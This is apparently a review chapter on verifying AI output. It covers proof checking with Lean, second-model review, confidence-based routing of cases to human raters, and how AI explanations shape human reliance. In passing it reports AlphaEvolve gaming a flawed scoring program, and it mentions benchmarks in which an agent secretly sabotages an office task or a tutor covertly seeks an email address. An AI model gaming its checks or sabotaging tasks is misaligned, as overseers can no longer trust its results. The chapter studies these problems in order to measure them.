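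Georgiev and colleagues describe a case in which AI systems carried out the whole sequence. AlphaEvolve found a construction for Kakeya sets in three-dimensional space over a finite field. These sets contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a formula for their size and proved it correct. The researchers compared the formula with sizes they had computed. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

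Writing a proof in Lean is much harder than checking it afterward. AlphaProof managed this one because the argument was elementary, though long, and Lean's library already contained the facts it relied on. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, AlphaProof had earlier solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it took far longer than human contestants are allowed.

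### Models that check models

No program can tell whether a tutorial is misleading or a sentence sounds natural. Developers often use a second language model to judge these qualities, but it can't guarantee a correct judgment. Its value depends on whether its mistakes differ from the first model's, as discussed in the previous section.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by the same model with review by another company's model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and inserted five errors into each. A fresh session of the same model, which saw only the finished piece, caught 56 of the 150 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 64. Both reviews caught 35 of the same errors, so together they caught 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude reviews together caught 64, or 42.7%.

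These results don't establish that a second review by a different model is more useful than a second review by the same one. GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer, since it alone caught as many errors as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 52% of the errors and the mixed pair caught 57%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two reviewers in the mixed pair also tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would have caught about 96 between them.

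These numbers are uncertain. They come from the first of three runs, and other combinations of runs gave 44.7% to 56.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0% to 42.7% for Claude pairs. The program that scored whether a reviewer had caught an error could also give credit for naming the right line even if the complaint was about something else, and Song did not check its results by hand.

Around 70% of each reviewer's findings matched no inserted error. Some of these may have been real flaws that nobody had inserted, but a person would have to check each one to find out. Of the 150 inserted errors, 65 were missed by both reviewers.

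A model used as a filter can also do harm by rejecting the wrong items. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied tests made of sentence pairs, where one sentence is supposed to be acceptable and the other not. A language model passes a pair if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Some pairs are mislabeled, and developers normally have native speakers look for these. Tang and Qu tested whether language models could do this instead, using 348 English pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs for which they had every individual human judgment.

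When the models had to choose the better sentence of each English pair, they caught only 9% to 20% of the labels that people rejected, while one human judge caught 47%. By the usual measure, agreement with the majority of human judges, the models scored 94% to 95%, slightly higher than a panel of five people. But a validator that approved every label would have done as well, because human judges supported the label on about 95% of the pairs.

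The pairs that the models wrongly rejected were a bigger problem. In one French pair, 92% of native speakers preferred the sentence with *copinages* to the same sentence with *plugs*, but six of the seven model validators flagged the pair as faulty, and eight of the ten language models under test got it wrong. Filtering tended to remove pairs like this, which people could judge but the tested models often got wrong, and so it made the test easier. Tang and Qu's main filter was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating each sentence separately. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the tested models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting everything that Gemini flagged raised their average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random left it unchanged.

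Part of this effect is ordinary difficulty, since the models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single human judge rejected. The filter barely changed the ranking of the ten models. Their average score was the same whether Gemini or people filtered the English pairs, and Tang and Qu found the same when they repeated the experiment on a Dutch set. The clearest harm was in French. Gemini's filter removed 426 pairs, of which people rejected the labels of only 85, and the models scored 3.4 points higher than on the human-filtered version. The ten models were all fairly small, so larger ones might behave differently. Tang and Qu recommend sending the pairs that a model flags to human judges instead of deleting them.

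### The wrong specification

A program tests only what its author specified, so if the specification is wrong, every candidate that passes may be wrong in the same way. Generating more candidates makes this worse, because it raises the chance that a wrong one will pass. Another model may at least detect a mistake that nobody specified in advance.

Gundawar and colleagues found a faulty specification in Calendar Scheduling, a benchmark they used that other researchers had built. Its grader compared each proposed meeting time with a single stored answer, although some problems had several, so it rejected correct plans until they rewrote it. Their critic for another benchmark, Meeting Planning, seems to accept plans it should reject. The task is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic, as they describe it, checks only that each planned meeting can take place, so it would accept a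 plan to meet one friend even when meeting more was possible.

A search as persistent as AlphaEvolve's soon finds such gaps. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system scored well by exploiting flaws in the scoring program. Suppose a curve has to stay above zero everywhere, but the program tests it at only 1,000 points. A curve that dips below zero between those points can still get an excellent score. They also saw the system exploit unreliable answers from cheap language models in the setup.

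Closing these gaps can take most of the human effort. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that the slowest part of using AlphaEvolve was revising the scoring rules until they matched the intended goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not known they needed to state. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours per problem on average, probably because their problems came from published mathematics, where others had already settled what counts as a better answer.

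A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but a person has to judge whether it is the intended theorem. If a mistranslation makes the assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will correctly accept a proof that does not establish the intended theorem.

Asking a second model to look for what is missing seems only a partial remedy. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 caught 58% of factual errors when given the original request, but only 21% of the cases where a needed function was missing.

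An expert still has to approve the domain model, which is harder than checking a plan. If the expert approves a model that leaves out visas, the critics will keep passing trips that the traveller cannot legally take, whereas wrongly approving one itinerary spoils only that trip.

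## Dividing cases between people and AI by confidence

When no program can check an answer, a person has to, and there are usually more answers than people have time to read. Confidence-based routing gives people the cases where the AI is unsure and accepts the AI's answer on the rest. Suppose a share q of the cases goes to people, who get a fraction h of them right where the AI would have got a fraction a. Then

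gain over the AI alone = q × (h − a)

The formula doesn't include people's accuracy on the other cases, so they can be worse than the AI on average and still help, as long as the router finds cases on which they are better.

### From repeated samples to a threshold

One way to get a confidence score is to sample the model's answer several times and measure how much the samples agree, as Jain and colleagues did. When the answers are free text, a program first has to group the ones that mean the same thing. The other way is to ask the model how sure it is.

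Neither number is necessarily calibrated, but developers can correct both using cases with known answers. If the model is right on only 70% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence, they replace 90% with 70%. Isotonic regression makes this correction across the whole scale and ensures that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. The developers then try different thresholds on the cases with known answers and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy.

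Besides calibration, routing requires discrimination, which means that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which questions to send to a person. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Isotonic regression can't repair poor discrimination because it never reverses the order of two cases.

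### Thirty more correct sentences

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. The human raters were online workers, whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Individually they averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote of five or six raters per sentence reached 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, which is still below the AI.)

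The researchers set the threshold at 62%, which sent 280 sentences to people. On these the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain is therefore

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

This is about 30 sentences, and it raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The combination achieves synergy because it is more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

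The AI made about 236 errors, but only 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people reviewed. Nobody checked the other 125 because the AI was confident in those answers, and they make up about 60% of the mistakes in the final result. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

The gain also took about 60 hours of rating, or two hours for every additional correct verdict, because each of the 280 sentences received five or six votes and raters averaged 25 sentences an hour. That may be worthwhile when the verdicts will train or test another model, but it would be a lot of work for everyday use.

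Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the true gain is probably a little under 1.6 points. But the gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold, because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. In a later round, when many of the raters had more practice, routing at the same threshold reached 90.3%. In another round, giving raters some of the evidence the AI had found raised the figure to 91.3%.

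### Four more correct answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether routing works as well outside fact-checking. They drew 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering expert science, reading long stories, looking up facts, logic puzzles and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They dropped one dataset from the routing experiments because the model answered 98.3% of its questions correctly, which left almost no room for improvement.

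The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model to state its confidence each time. They compared this self-report with a score based on agreement among the samples. After isotonic regression, the self-report predicted slightly better which answers were right, so they used it for routing. Unlike Jain and colleagues, they set their thresholds on one part of the data (634 questions) and measured accuracy on the rest (952 questions).

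On those 952 questions, the AI alone scored 68.9%, a majority vote of three online workers scored 49.9%, and the best routing rules scored 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone comes to four questions, three from FACTS Search, a fact-lookup dataset, and one from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The study was too small to distinguish such a gain from zero. Xu and colleagues estimate that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm if there was no gain.

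A perfect router would choose the right answer whenever either the people or the AI had it. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the share of questions that the AI gets wrong and people get right. Xu and colleagues put that share at 8.9%. If it holds for the 952 test questions, the ceiling is 68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8%, and the other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | People right | People wrong |
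|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| AI wrong | 8.9% | 22.2% |

There were three times as many questions that only the AI got right as questions that only people got right, so routing questions carelessly does more harm than good. Questions that were hard for the AI also tended to be hard for people. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on half of the 31.1% of questions that the AI got wrong, or about 15.5% of all questions, rather than the actual 8.9%.

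Even 77.8% overstates what a real router could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least one of them will be right 75% of the time, but no router could identify which one. Some of the 8.9% must come from this kind of luck.

Actual routing captured less than a twentieth of the possible improvement, partly because confidence often failed to identify the AI's errors. On the three deception datasets, every confidence score the researchers tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. In one of them, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carries out an ordinary office task and may also be secretly sabotaging it. GPT-5-mini was highly confident but wrong in about 40% of these cases. Yet people had the most to add on two of the deception datasets. In Hidden Agenda, for example, people noticed a tutor trying to get someone's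 email address, while the AI detected suspicious links.

With all the datasets combined, the best confidence scores predicted whether the AI would be right with an AUROC of about 0.8. But sending low-confidence questions to people improves accuracy only if people do better on those questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the AI scored 19.3% and people scored 12.5%, so handing the questions to people would have lowered accuracy even though the AI's low confidence was justified.

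### When people get only the hard cases

Accuracy on hard cases followed a similar pattern in both studies, even though the studies look contradictory. The AI's accuracy fell steeply on the cases where it was least confident, and people's accuracy fell less.

| | Fact-checking | Nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| People's margin over the AI | −7.1 | −19.0 |
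| AI, least confident cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, least confident cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| People's margin over the AI | +10.8 | −2.5 |

People's margin over AI was 17.9 points better on the hard cases than on all cases in the first study, and 16.5 points better in the second. That was enough to overcome a deficit of 7 points but not one of 19. The comparison is rough because the second study's hard cases were 122 test questions from the lowest tenth of each dataset by confidence (the lowest fifth for one dataset), not all cases below a fixed threshold. Still, it suggests that the gap between people and AI across all cases explains most of the difference between the studies' results.

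Results also varied in ways the averages don't show. On the lowest-confidence FACTS Search questions, people got nine of 20 right and the AI got six, which would account for the three-question gain on that dataset.

If this is the right explanation, routing to the same people will help less as models improve, unless the models' accuracy on the hard cases stays low. Both AI systems were already well behind the best available by late 2026. Jain and colleagues, for example, built theirs on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts, however, would start less far behind the models. Xu and colleagues tested only lay people, and they note that specialists might have changed the result on the science questions. The participants in their "people alone" condition could also use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

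A working router would also change the raters' job, because they would see only the hard sentences. The 71.3% in the fact-checking study came from people who rated the whole set, and the researchers picked out the 280 hard sentences afterwards. In the next round, raters saw only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. Their pace fell from 25 sentences an hour to 14, although most of them also had material from the AI to read. Unaided individuals scored 67.3% on the 280 sentences. Replacing the majority vote with one such rater per sentence lowers the gain calculated with the formula from 1.6 points to 1.0.

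### Learning to defer

A threshold on the AI's confidence doesn't account for how likely a person is to get the case right. The ideal rule sends a case to a person whenever the person is more likely than the AI to be right, so it needs estimates for both. Learning to defer methods train a model to make this comparison, using examples that include people's past answers. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, credit a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues with first analysing this approach. Developers can train the model that assigns cases together with the AI, so that the AI concentrates on cases that people handle badly and neglects those it will hand over anyway.

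The method would avoid sending people exam questions they can't answer. But it requires a lot of data about those people, and Campagner and colleagues report that later work showed that finding the best division of cases is computationally infeasible in general. The standard versions also assume that people's abilities stay fixed. In the fact-checking study, individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, so a router trained on the first round would have underestimated raters' accuracy in later rounds and sent them too few cases.

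Xu and colleagues tried the simpler approach of asking people how confident they were. One of their rules used the human answer only if the person's confidence was high and the AI's was low. It was among the rules that reached 69.3%, but it needs a human answer to every question where the AI's confidence is low, even when it ends up using the AI's answer.

The researchers also looked for signs other than confidence that a question should go to a person. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one lookup, such as the oldest film a particular actress had produced, while the AI did better on questions that chained several facts together. A router could use this pattern, but the researchers found it by reading the 12 questions afterwards and have not tested it on new ones.

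### Weighing both answers

Routing uses one answer and discards the other. If both are available, it is possible to combine them, giving each a weight according to how reliable it is. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, do this with Bayes' rule. For each possible answer j, when the person has said i,

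P(j is true) ∝ P(person says i when j is true) × P(j according to the calibrated model)

The sign ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a person who judges 80% of both true and false sentences correctly says that a sentence is false, while the model gives it a 90% chance of being true. "True" gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and "false" gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the sentence is probably true (69%). If the model had given it a 70% chance, the products would be 0.14 and 0.24, and the sentence would probably be false, as the person said.

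In this simple case, the model's answer is chosen whenever the model's confidence is above 80%, which is the person's accuracy. Weighing the answers therefore gives the same decisions as routing with a threshold of 80%. The formula assumes that the person is as accurate on the model's hard cases as on its easy ones. In the fact-checking study, however, the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time overall but only 71.3% on the hard sentences, so the threshold that worked best was much lower, at 62%.

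Weighing can do more than routing when there are more than two possible answers or when a person is better at recognising some things than others. Kerrigan and colleagues tested it on two sets of photographs that people and models had sorted into 10 or 16 categories. On the first set, people misclassified 4.6% of the photographs, the model 6.1%, and the combination 2.9%. On the second, which used deliberately distorted pictures, the error rates were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. As few as ten labelled pictures were enough to set the weights.

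This method removed a much larger share of errors than routing did, but the conditions were also better. People were slightly more accurate than the models, and the two made fairly independent mistakes. Every picture needed a human label, so the method saved no human work. The model's probabilities were essential, because a weighted vote between two bare labels always picks the one with the larger weight, so it can't be more accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

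People can rate their confidence too. Steyvers and colleagues (2022) built a Bayesian model of object recognition that used people's confidence ratings along with the AI's, and the combination again beat either one alone. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced that model with a simple regression and applied it to a harder task, predicting the results of neuroscience experiments.

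The researchers used 100 summaries of published studies, each paired with a version in which GPT-4 had changed the result, for instance from "decreases" to "increases". The task was to pick the real summary. A group of 171 neuroscientists judged three pairs each and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. The AI systems were three versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Each chose the version whose wording it scored as more predictable, and the difference between the two scores served as its confidence.

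The regression turns every judgment into a number, positive for the first version and negative for the second, whose size is the confidence. It multiplies each number by a weight learned from other pairs and adds them up:

evidence = β₀ + β_H × x_H + β_M × x_M

A logistic function then converts the total into a probability that the first version is real. Suppose the weights are 0.02 for the person and 2 for the model, and β₀ is zero. If the person chooses the first version with confidence 80 and the model chooses the second with confidence 0.5, the total is 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6, which gives a probability of about 65% for the first version.

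Adding a human improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models, even though the models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists. The three models' errors were more similar to one another's than to people's, so a human added more new information than another model did. The regression also predicted better than the Bayesian method and ran in seconds, while the Bayesian method would have needed 12 or 13 days.

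Yáñez and colleagues tried to give teamwork a chance to help by using the test pairs on which the models' lead over people was smaller and by not using models they knew to be stronger. They acknowledge that people may have nothing to add when the model is much better than they are, as happened on most of the nine datasets.

### Conditions for beating both members

Campagner and colleagues work out exactly when a combination achieves synergy, whether a router, a formula or a person makes the final decision. Their conditions apply to questions with two possible answers, and they follow from simple counting. A final answer gains on the AI when it is right and the AI was wrong, and loses when it is wrong and the AI was right. Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final answer is the one they agree on. Gains and losses can then come only from disagreements, and the combination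 beats both members if and only if two things are true:

- When the final answer follows the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not.
- When the final answer follows the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not.

The first condition makes the combination better than the AI, and the second makes it better than the person. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first needs checking, because a combination that beats the AI also beats the person. Neither condition involves the overall accuracy of the person or the AI. Campagner and colleagues cite a related proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on overall accuracies cannot, in general, produce synergy.

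A router always meets the assumption about agreement because its final answer is one of the two original answers. In clinical practice, doctors sometimes abandon an answer even when the AI agrees with it. This adds a correction to both conditions, which can help or hurt depending on how often these changes of mind are right.

Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's opinion and then decided. Only three showed synergy. Here is one that failed and one that succeeded:

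| | Knee scans | Videos of bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor rightly kept own answer against the AI | 202 | 954 |
| Doctor wrongly kept own answer against the AI | 238 | 251 |
| Doctor rightly switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 827 |
| Doctor wrongly switched to the AI's answer | 21 | 540 |
| Accuracy of doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of final decision | 77% | 80% |

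With the knee scans, doctors who stood by their own answer were wrong more often than right (238 against 202), so the first condition failed and the final decisions were worse than the AI's. This condition failed in all four studies without synergy, and the AI was more accurate than the doctors in each. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

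Their counts suggest that under-reliance on the AI was a larger problem than excessive deference. In the four failures, doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. When they had been right and the AI wrong, they kept the right answer about 85% of the time or more, but when they had been wrong and the AI right, they switched in only 16% to 41% of cases. A more accurate AI makes the first condition harder to meet because the person is wrong in more of the disagreements.

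Checking these conditions requires cases with known answers, and people often have to decide how far to trust an AI before they have any. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study this situation for numerical predictions. They ask when someone can be sure that taking account of the AI will beat ignoring it, which is a gain over the unaided human and so a lower standard than synergy. If the person knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any new information in them would be useful. Without that knowledge, a guarantee depends on whether the person and the AI tend to err in the same direction. It exists if and only if

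γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's predictions that is noise)

Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ is the highest possible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's. If δ is 0.4 and a quarter of the variation in the person's predictions is noise, γ must be below 0.1. For a better forecaster, whose predictions have only a tenth of their variation from noise, γ must be below 0.04. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or negative, and the person can safely give the AI at least a little weight.

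Byun and Wilder compared human and AI errors on real forecasting and social science questions and found that the errors tended to go in the same direction. Telling the AI to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

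## What to show the person who checks

When a router sends a person a sentence because the AI's confidence was low, the AI has already searched the web, picked out quotations and reached a verdict. The interface can show the person all, some or none of this work. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI's verdict was right on only 60.5% of the 280 hard sentences, so it is poor advice for raters who are more accurate than that on their own. The quotations may still be useful, because the AI can find the right page and misread it.

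The assistant in that study could display five kinds of information. In an example about whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, they were:

- search results, meaning the queries the assistant had issued (such as "recommended daily value of vitamin c") with links and short extracts
- evidence, a few quotations selected from those results, such as one stating that adults need 40 mg a day and another that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg
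- reasoning, which split the sentence into separate claims and explained how the quotations bore on each
- verdicts, "accurate" or "inaccurate", on each claim and on the whole sentence
- confidence in the overall verdict, here "high (95%)"

A program made sure that every quotation matched the search results word for word. The researchers also tried a debate display with two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

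### Evidence and verdicts

Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments at once, each with its own group of about 72 online raters. One group worked unaided, eight saw different selections from the list, and one saw the debate. The interface warned assisted raters in several places that the assistant could be wrong. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the hard sentences for five of the experiments.

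| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

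(The 45% follows from the other numbers in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for unaided raters, but only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.)

Evidence with search results was the only display that raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong. Reasoning with verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but it did so much damage when the AI was wrong that little of the gain remained. If the AI is right on a share a of the cases,

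change in accuracy = a × (gain when it is right) − (1 − a) × (loss when it is wrong)

For this display the change is 0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5, or about 2.4 points, compared with 6 points for evidence.

The ranking depends on which sentences the raters get. If the gains and losses stayed the same across the full set, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, reasoning with verdicts would raise accuracy by about 11 points and evidence by only 7. A developer who tested both displays on the full set would then choose the wrong one for the hard cases. In a later round, Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. But the AI was more accurate than the raters on those sentences, so there was little reason to ask them.

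The advantage of evidence is less certain than the table suggests. If evidence had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference from the unaided group at least this large 2.3% of the time (p = 0.023). But the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group. If none of them had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 19% of the time. Evidence was significantly better than either the debate or a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other displays, including search results alone. When the researchers repeated the comparison with raters who could earn a bonus, accuracy was 68.9% without help and 72.4% with evidence, and the difference was not significant.

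The AI had also selected the evidence that raters saw. They were always shown output from a run that had reached the AI's final verdict, so when that verdict was wrong, they read quotations from a run that had reached the same wrong conclusion. They still did at least as well as unaided raters, which suggests that many of the AI's mistakes came from misinterpreting the material rather than failing to find it.

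The debate result is weak evidence about debate as a method. The assistant had not been trained to argue for both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display, so they may have ignored it. All the displays slowed raters down. Search results alone took the most time, perhaps because raters had no quotations to guide them.

### What the measure of over-reliance leaves out

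Jain and colleagues counted over-reliance as a fall in accuracy, compared with unaided raters, on sentences where the AI was wrong. They counted under-reliance as any mistake a rater made on sentences where the AI was right. Only the first measure accounts for how people perform without help. Unaided raters were wrong on 28.7% of the sentences that the AI got right, though they had seen no advice to reject. An assisted rater who makes the same mistakes counts as under-relying, even if the display contained nothing that would have prevented them.

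Both measures also sort sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, even for displays that hid the verdict. Suppose the assistant quotes a page with the correct date of a battle, misreads it and calls a true sentence false. A rater who trusts the quotation will get the right answer, yet the sentence counts as one where the AI was wrong. The 64.0% in the table may therefore include both people who resisted bad evidence and people who followed good evidence. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest that checking whether the intermediate steps were right would give a more accurate measure.

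*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance on AI by outcomes. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for the person to take the AI's answer when unsure, but this counts as over-reliance under the usual definition if the answer turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy instead, so that relying on the AI is appropriate when it should be expected to do better than the person, given what is known at the time.

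Fok's standard changes how we should judge some of the raters in the fact-checking study. Unaided raters were more accurate than the AI on the hard sentences, so a rater who copied every AI verdict would be relying on it too much, even on sentences where it happened to be right. Grading by outcomes would count those sentences as successes. But the standard is difficult to apply because it requires estimates of both the rater's and the AI's accuracy, which raters seldom have. Fok also recommends measuring the team's overall accuracy, which avoids deciding what appropriate reliance is. However, accuracy alone would not have shown why showing reasoning alongside verdicts helped so little.

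### Practised raters

In a third wave of experiments, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of raters, many of whom now had more experience. Unaided accuracy on the hard sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly higher than raters had earlier achieved with evidence. Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. Raters who saw the full output, with verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than with no help. The same output without the confidence score made no clear difference.

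Practice should have this effect if experienced raters can find the relevant pages themselves. They would then learn less from the evidence, and a wrong verdict could overturn more correct answers. Practice may also explain some of the improvement over unaided raters in the earlier routing experiment, which reached 91.3% with evidence-assisted raters, because that experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before.

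However, the third wave did not isolate the effect of practice. Nobody assigned raters to practise or not, and those who kept returning may have been better from the start. Some had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and the same person could take part in more than one third-wave experiment. It is reasonable to conclude that a display that helps one group may not help a more skilled one, but it is much less clear how quickly the benefit disappears or whether practice alone removes it.

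Paying for accuracy had a smaller effect. Raters in the bonus experiments could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, but overall accuracy did not change significantly. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

### Why explanations persuade

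Other researchers had already found the same pattern with simpler AI systems. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Earlier studies had reported that explanations made human-AI teams more accurate, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

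On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, more than either alone. Also highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's answer gave 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing the answer with its confidence in any of the three tasks, even when a human expert had prepared them. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

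The book reviews were an exception, as explanations raised accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help. The interface told participants after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to discount the AI's answers despite the explanations.

The researchers also tried highlighting the words that supported each possible answer. This did less harm than a one-sided explanation when the AI was wrong, but it also helped less when the AI was right. Another version showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed less with the uncertain answers, but the human-AI team's accuracy did not improve significantly.

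Fok illustrates the problem with a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the opening sentence. That sentence is positive, and it may well be what led the AI to its answer. But someone who reads only the highlighted words will agree with the AI, because they leave out the rest of the review. An explanation can therefore mislead even when it accurately shows how an AI reached a wrong answer.

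Explanations from language models may be even more persuasive, because training on people's preferences can reward answers for looking sound. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, and that someone who does not want to work through one may judge it by how fluent or expert it sounds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, in which case the rater would serve no purpose.

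### Explanations that are easy to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people accept wrong answers partly because checking takes effort. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage can take as much effort as answering the question without it. If an explanation made checking much easier than doing the task alone, people should check more and accept fewer wrong answers.

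They tested this with mazes. Participants had to decide which of four exits could be reached from the start, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On 50 × 50 mazes, which are much harder to solve, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were tedious to follow and worked no better than the suggestion alone. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

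The bonus in the fact-checking study had no such effect on raters who saw verdicts. One possible reason is that anyone willing to trace the path through a maze can find the wall, while someone who reads a fact-check carefully may still not notice what it leaves out. The maze experiment also made errors easier to catch because every explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible sign of the error. A language model can give a wrong answer with a coherent argument and no obvious gap.

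Fok makes the stronger claim that an explanation produces synergy only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia article, the person can verify the answer by reading those few words. The highlight in the film review has the same format, but the reader still has to read the whole review to check the answer. An explanation's value depends on how much work it saves, and a partial check can be enough. Fok suggests that drawing 90% of the path through a maze would probably still help.

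Even a good explanation may let a person confirm that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. In a maze, a complete path to an exit proves that the exit can be reached. If the path goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the AI may still have picked the right exit. The person then has to solve the maze unaided, or may reject a correct answer because of the bad explanation. Some answers can't be checked at the time the person must decide. For example, no explanation can confirm a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the person nor the AI can know.

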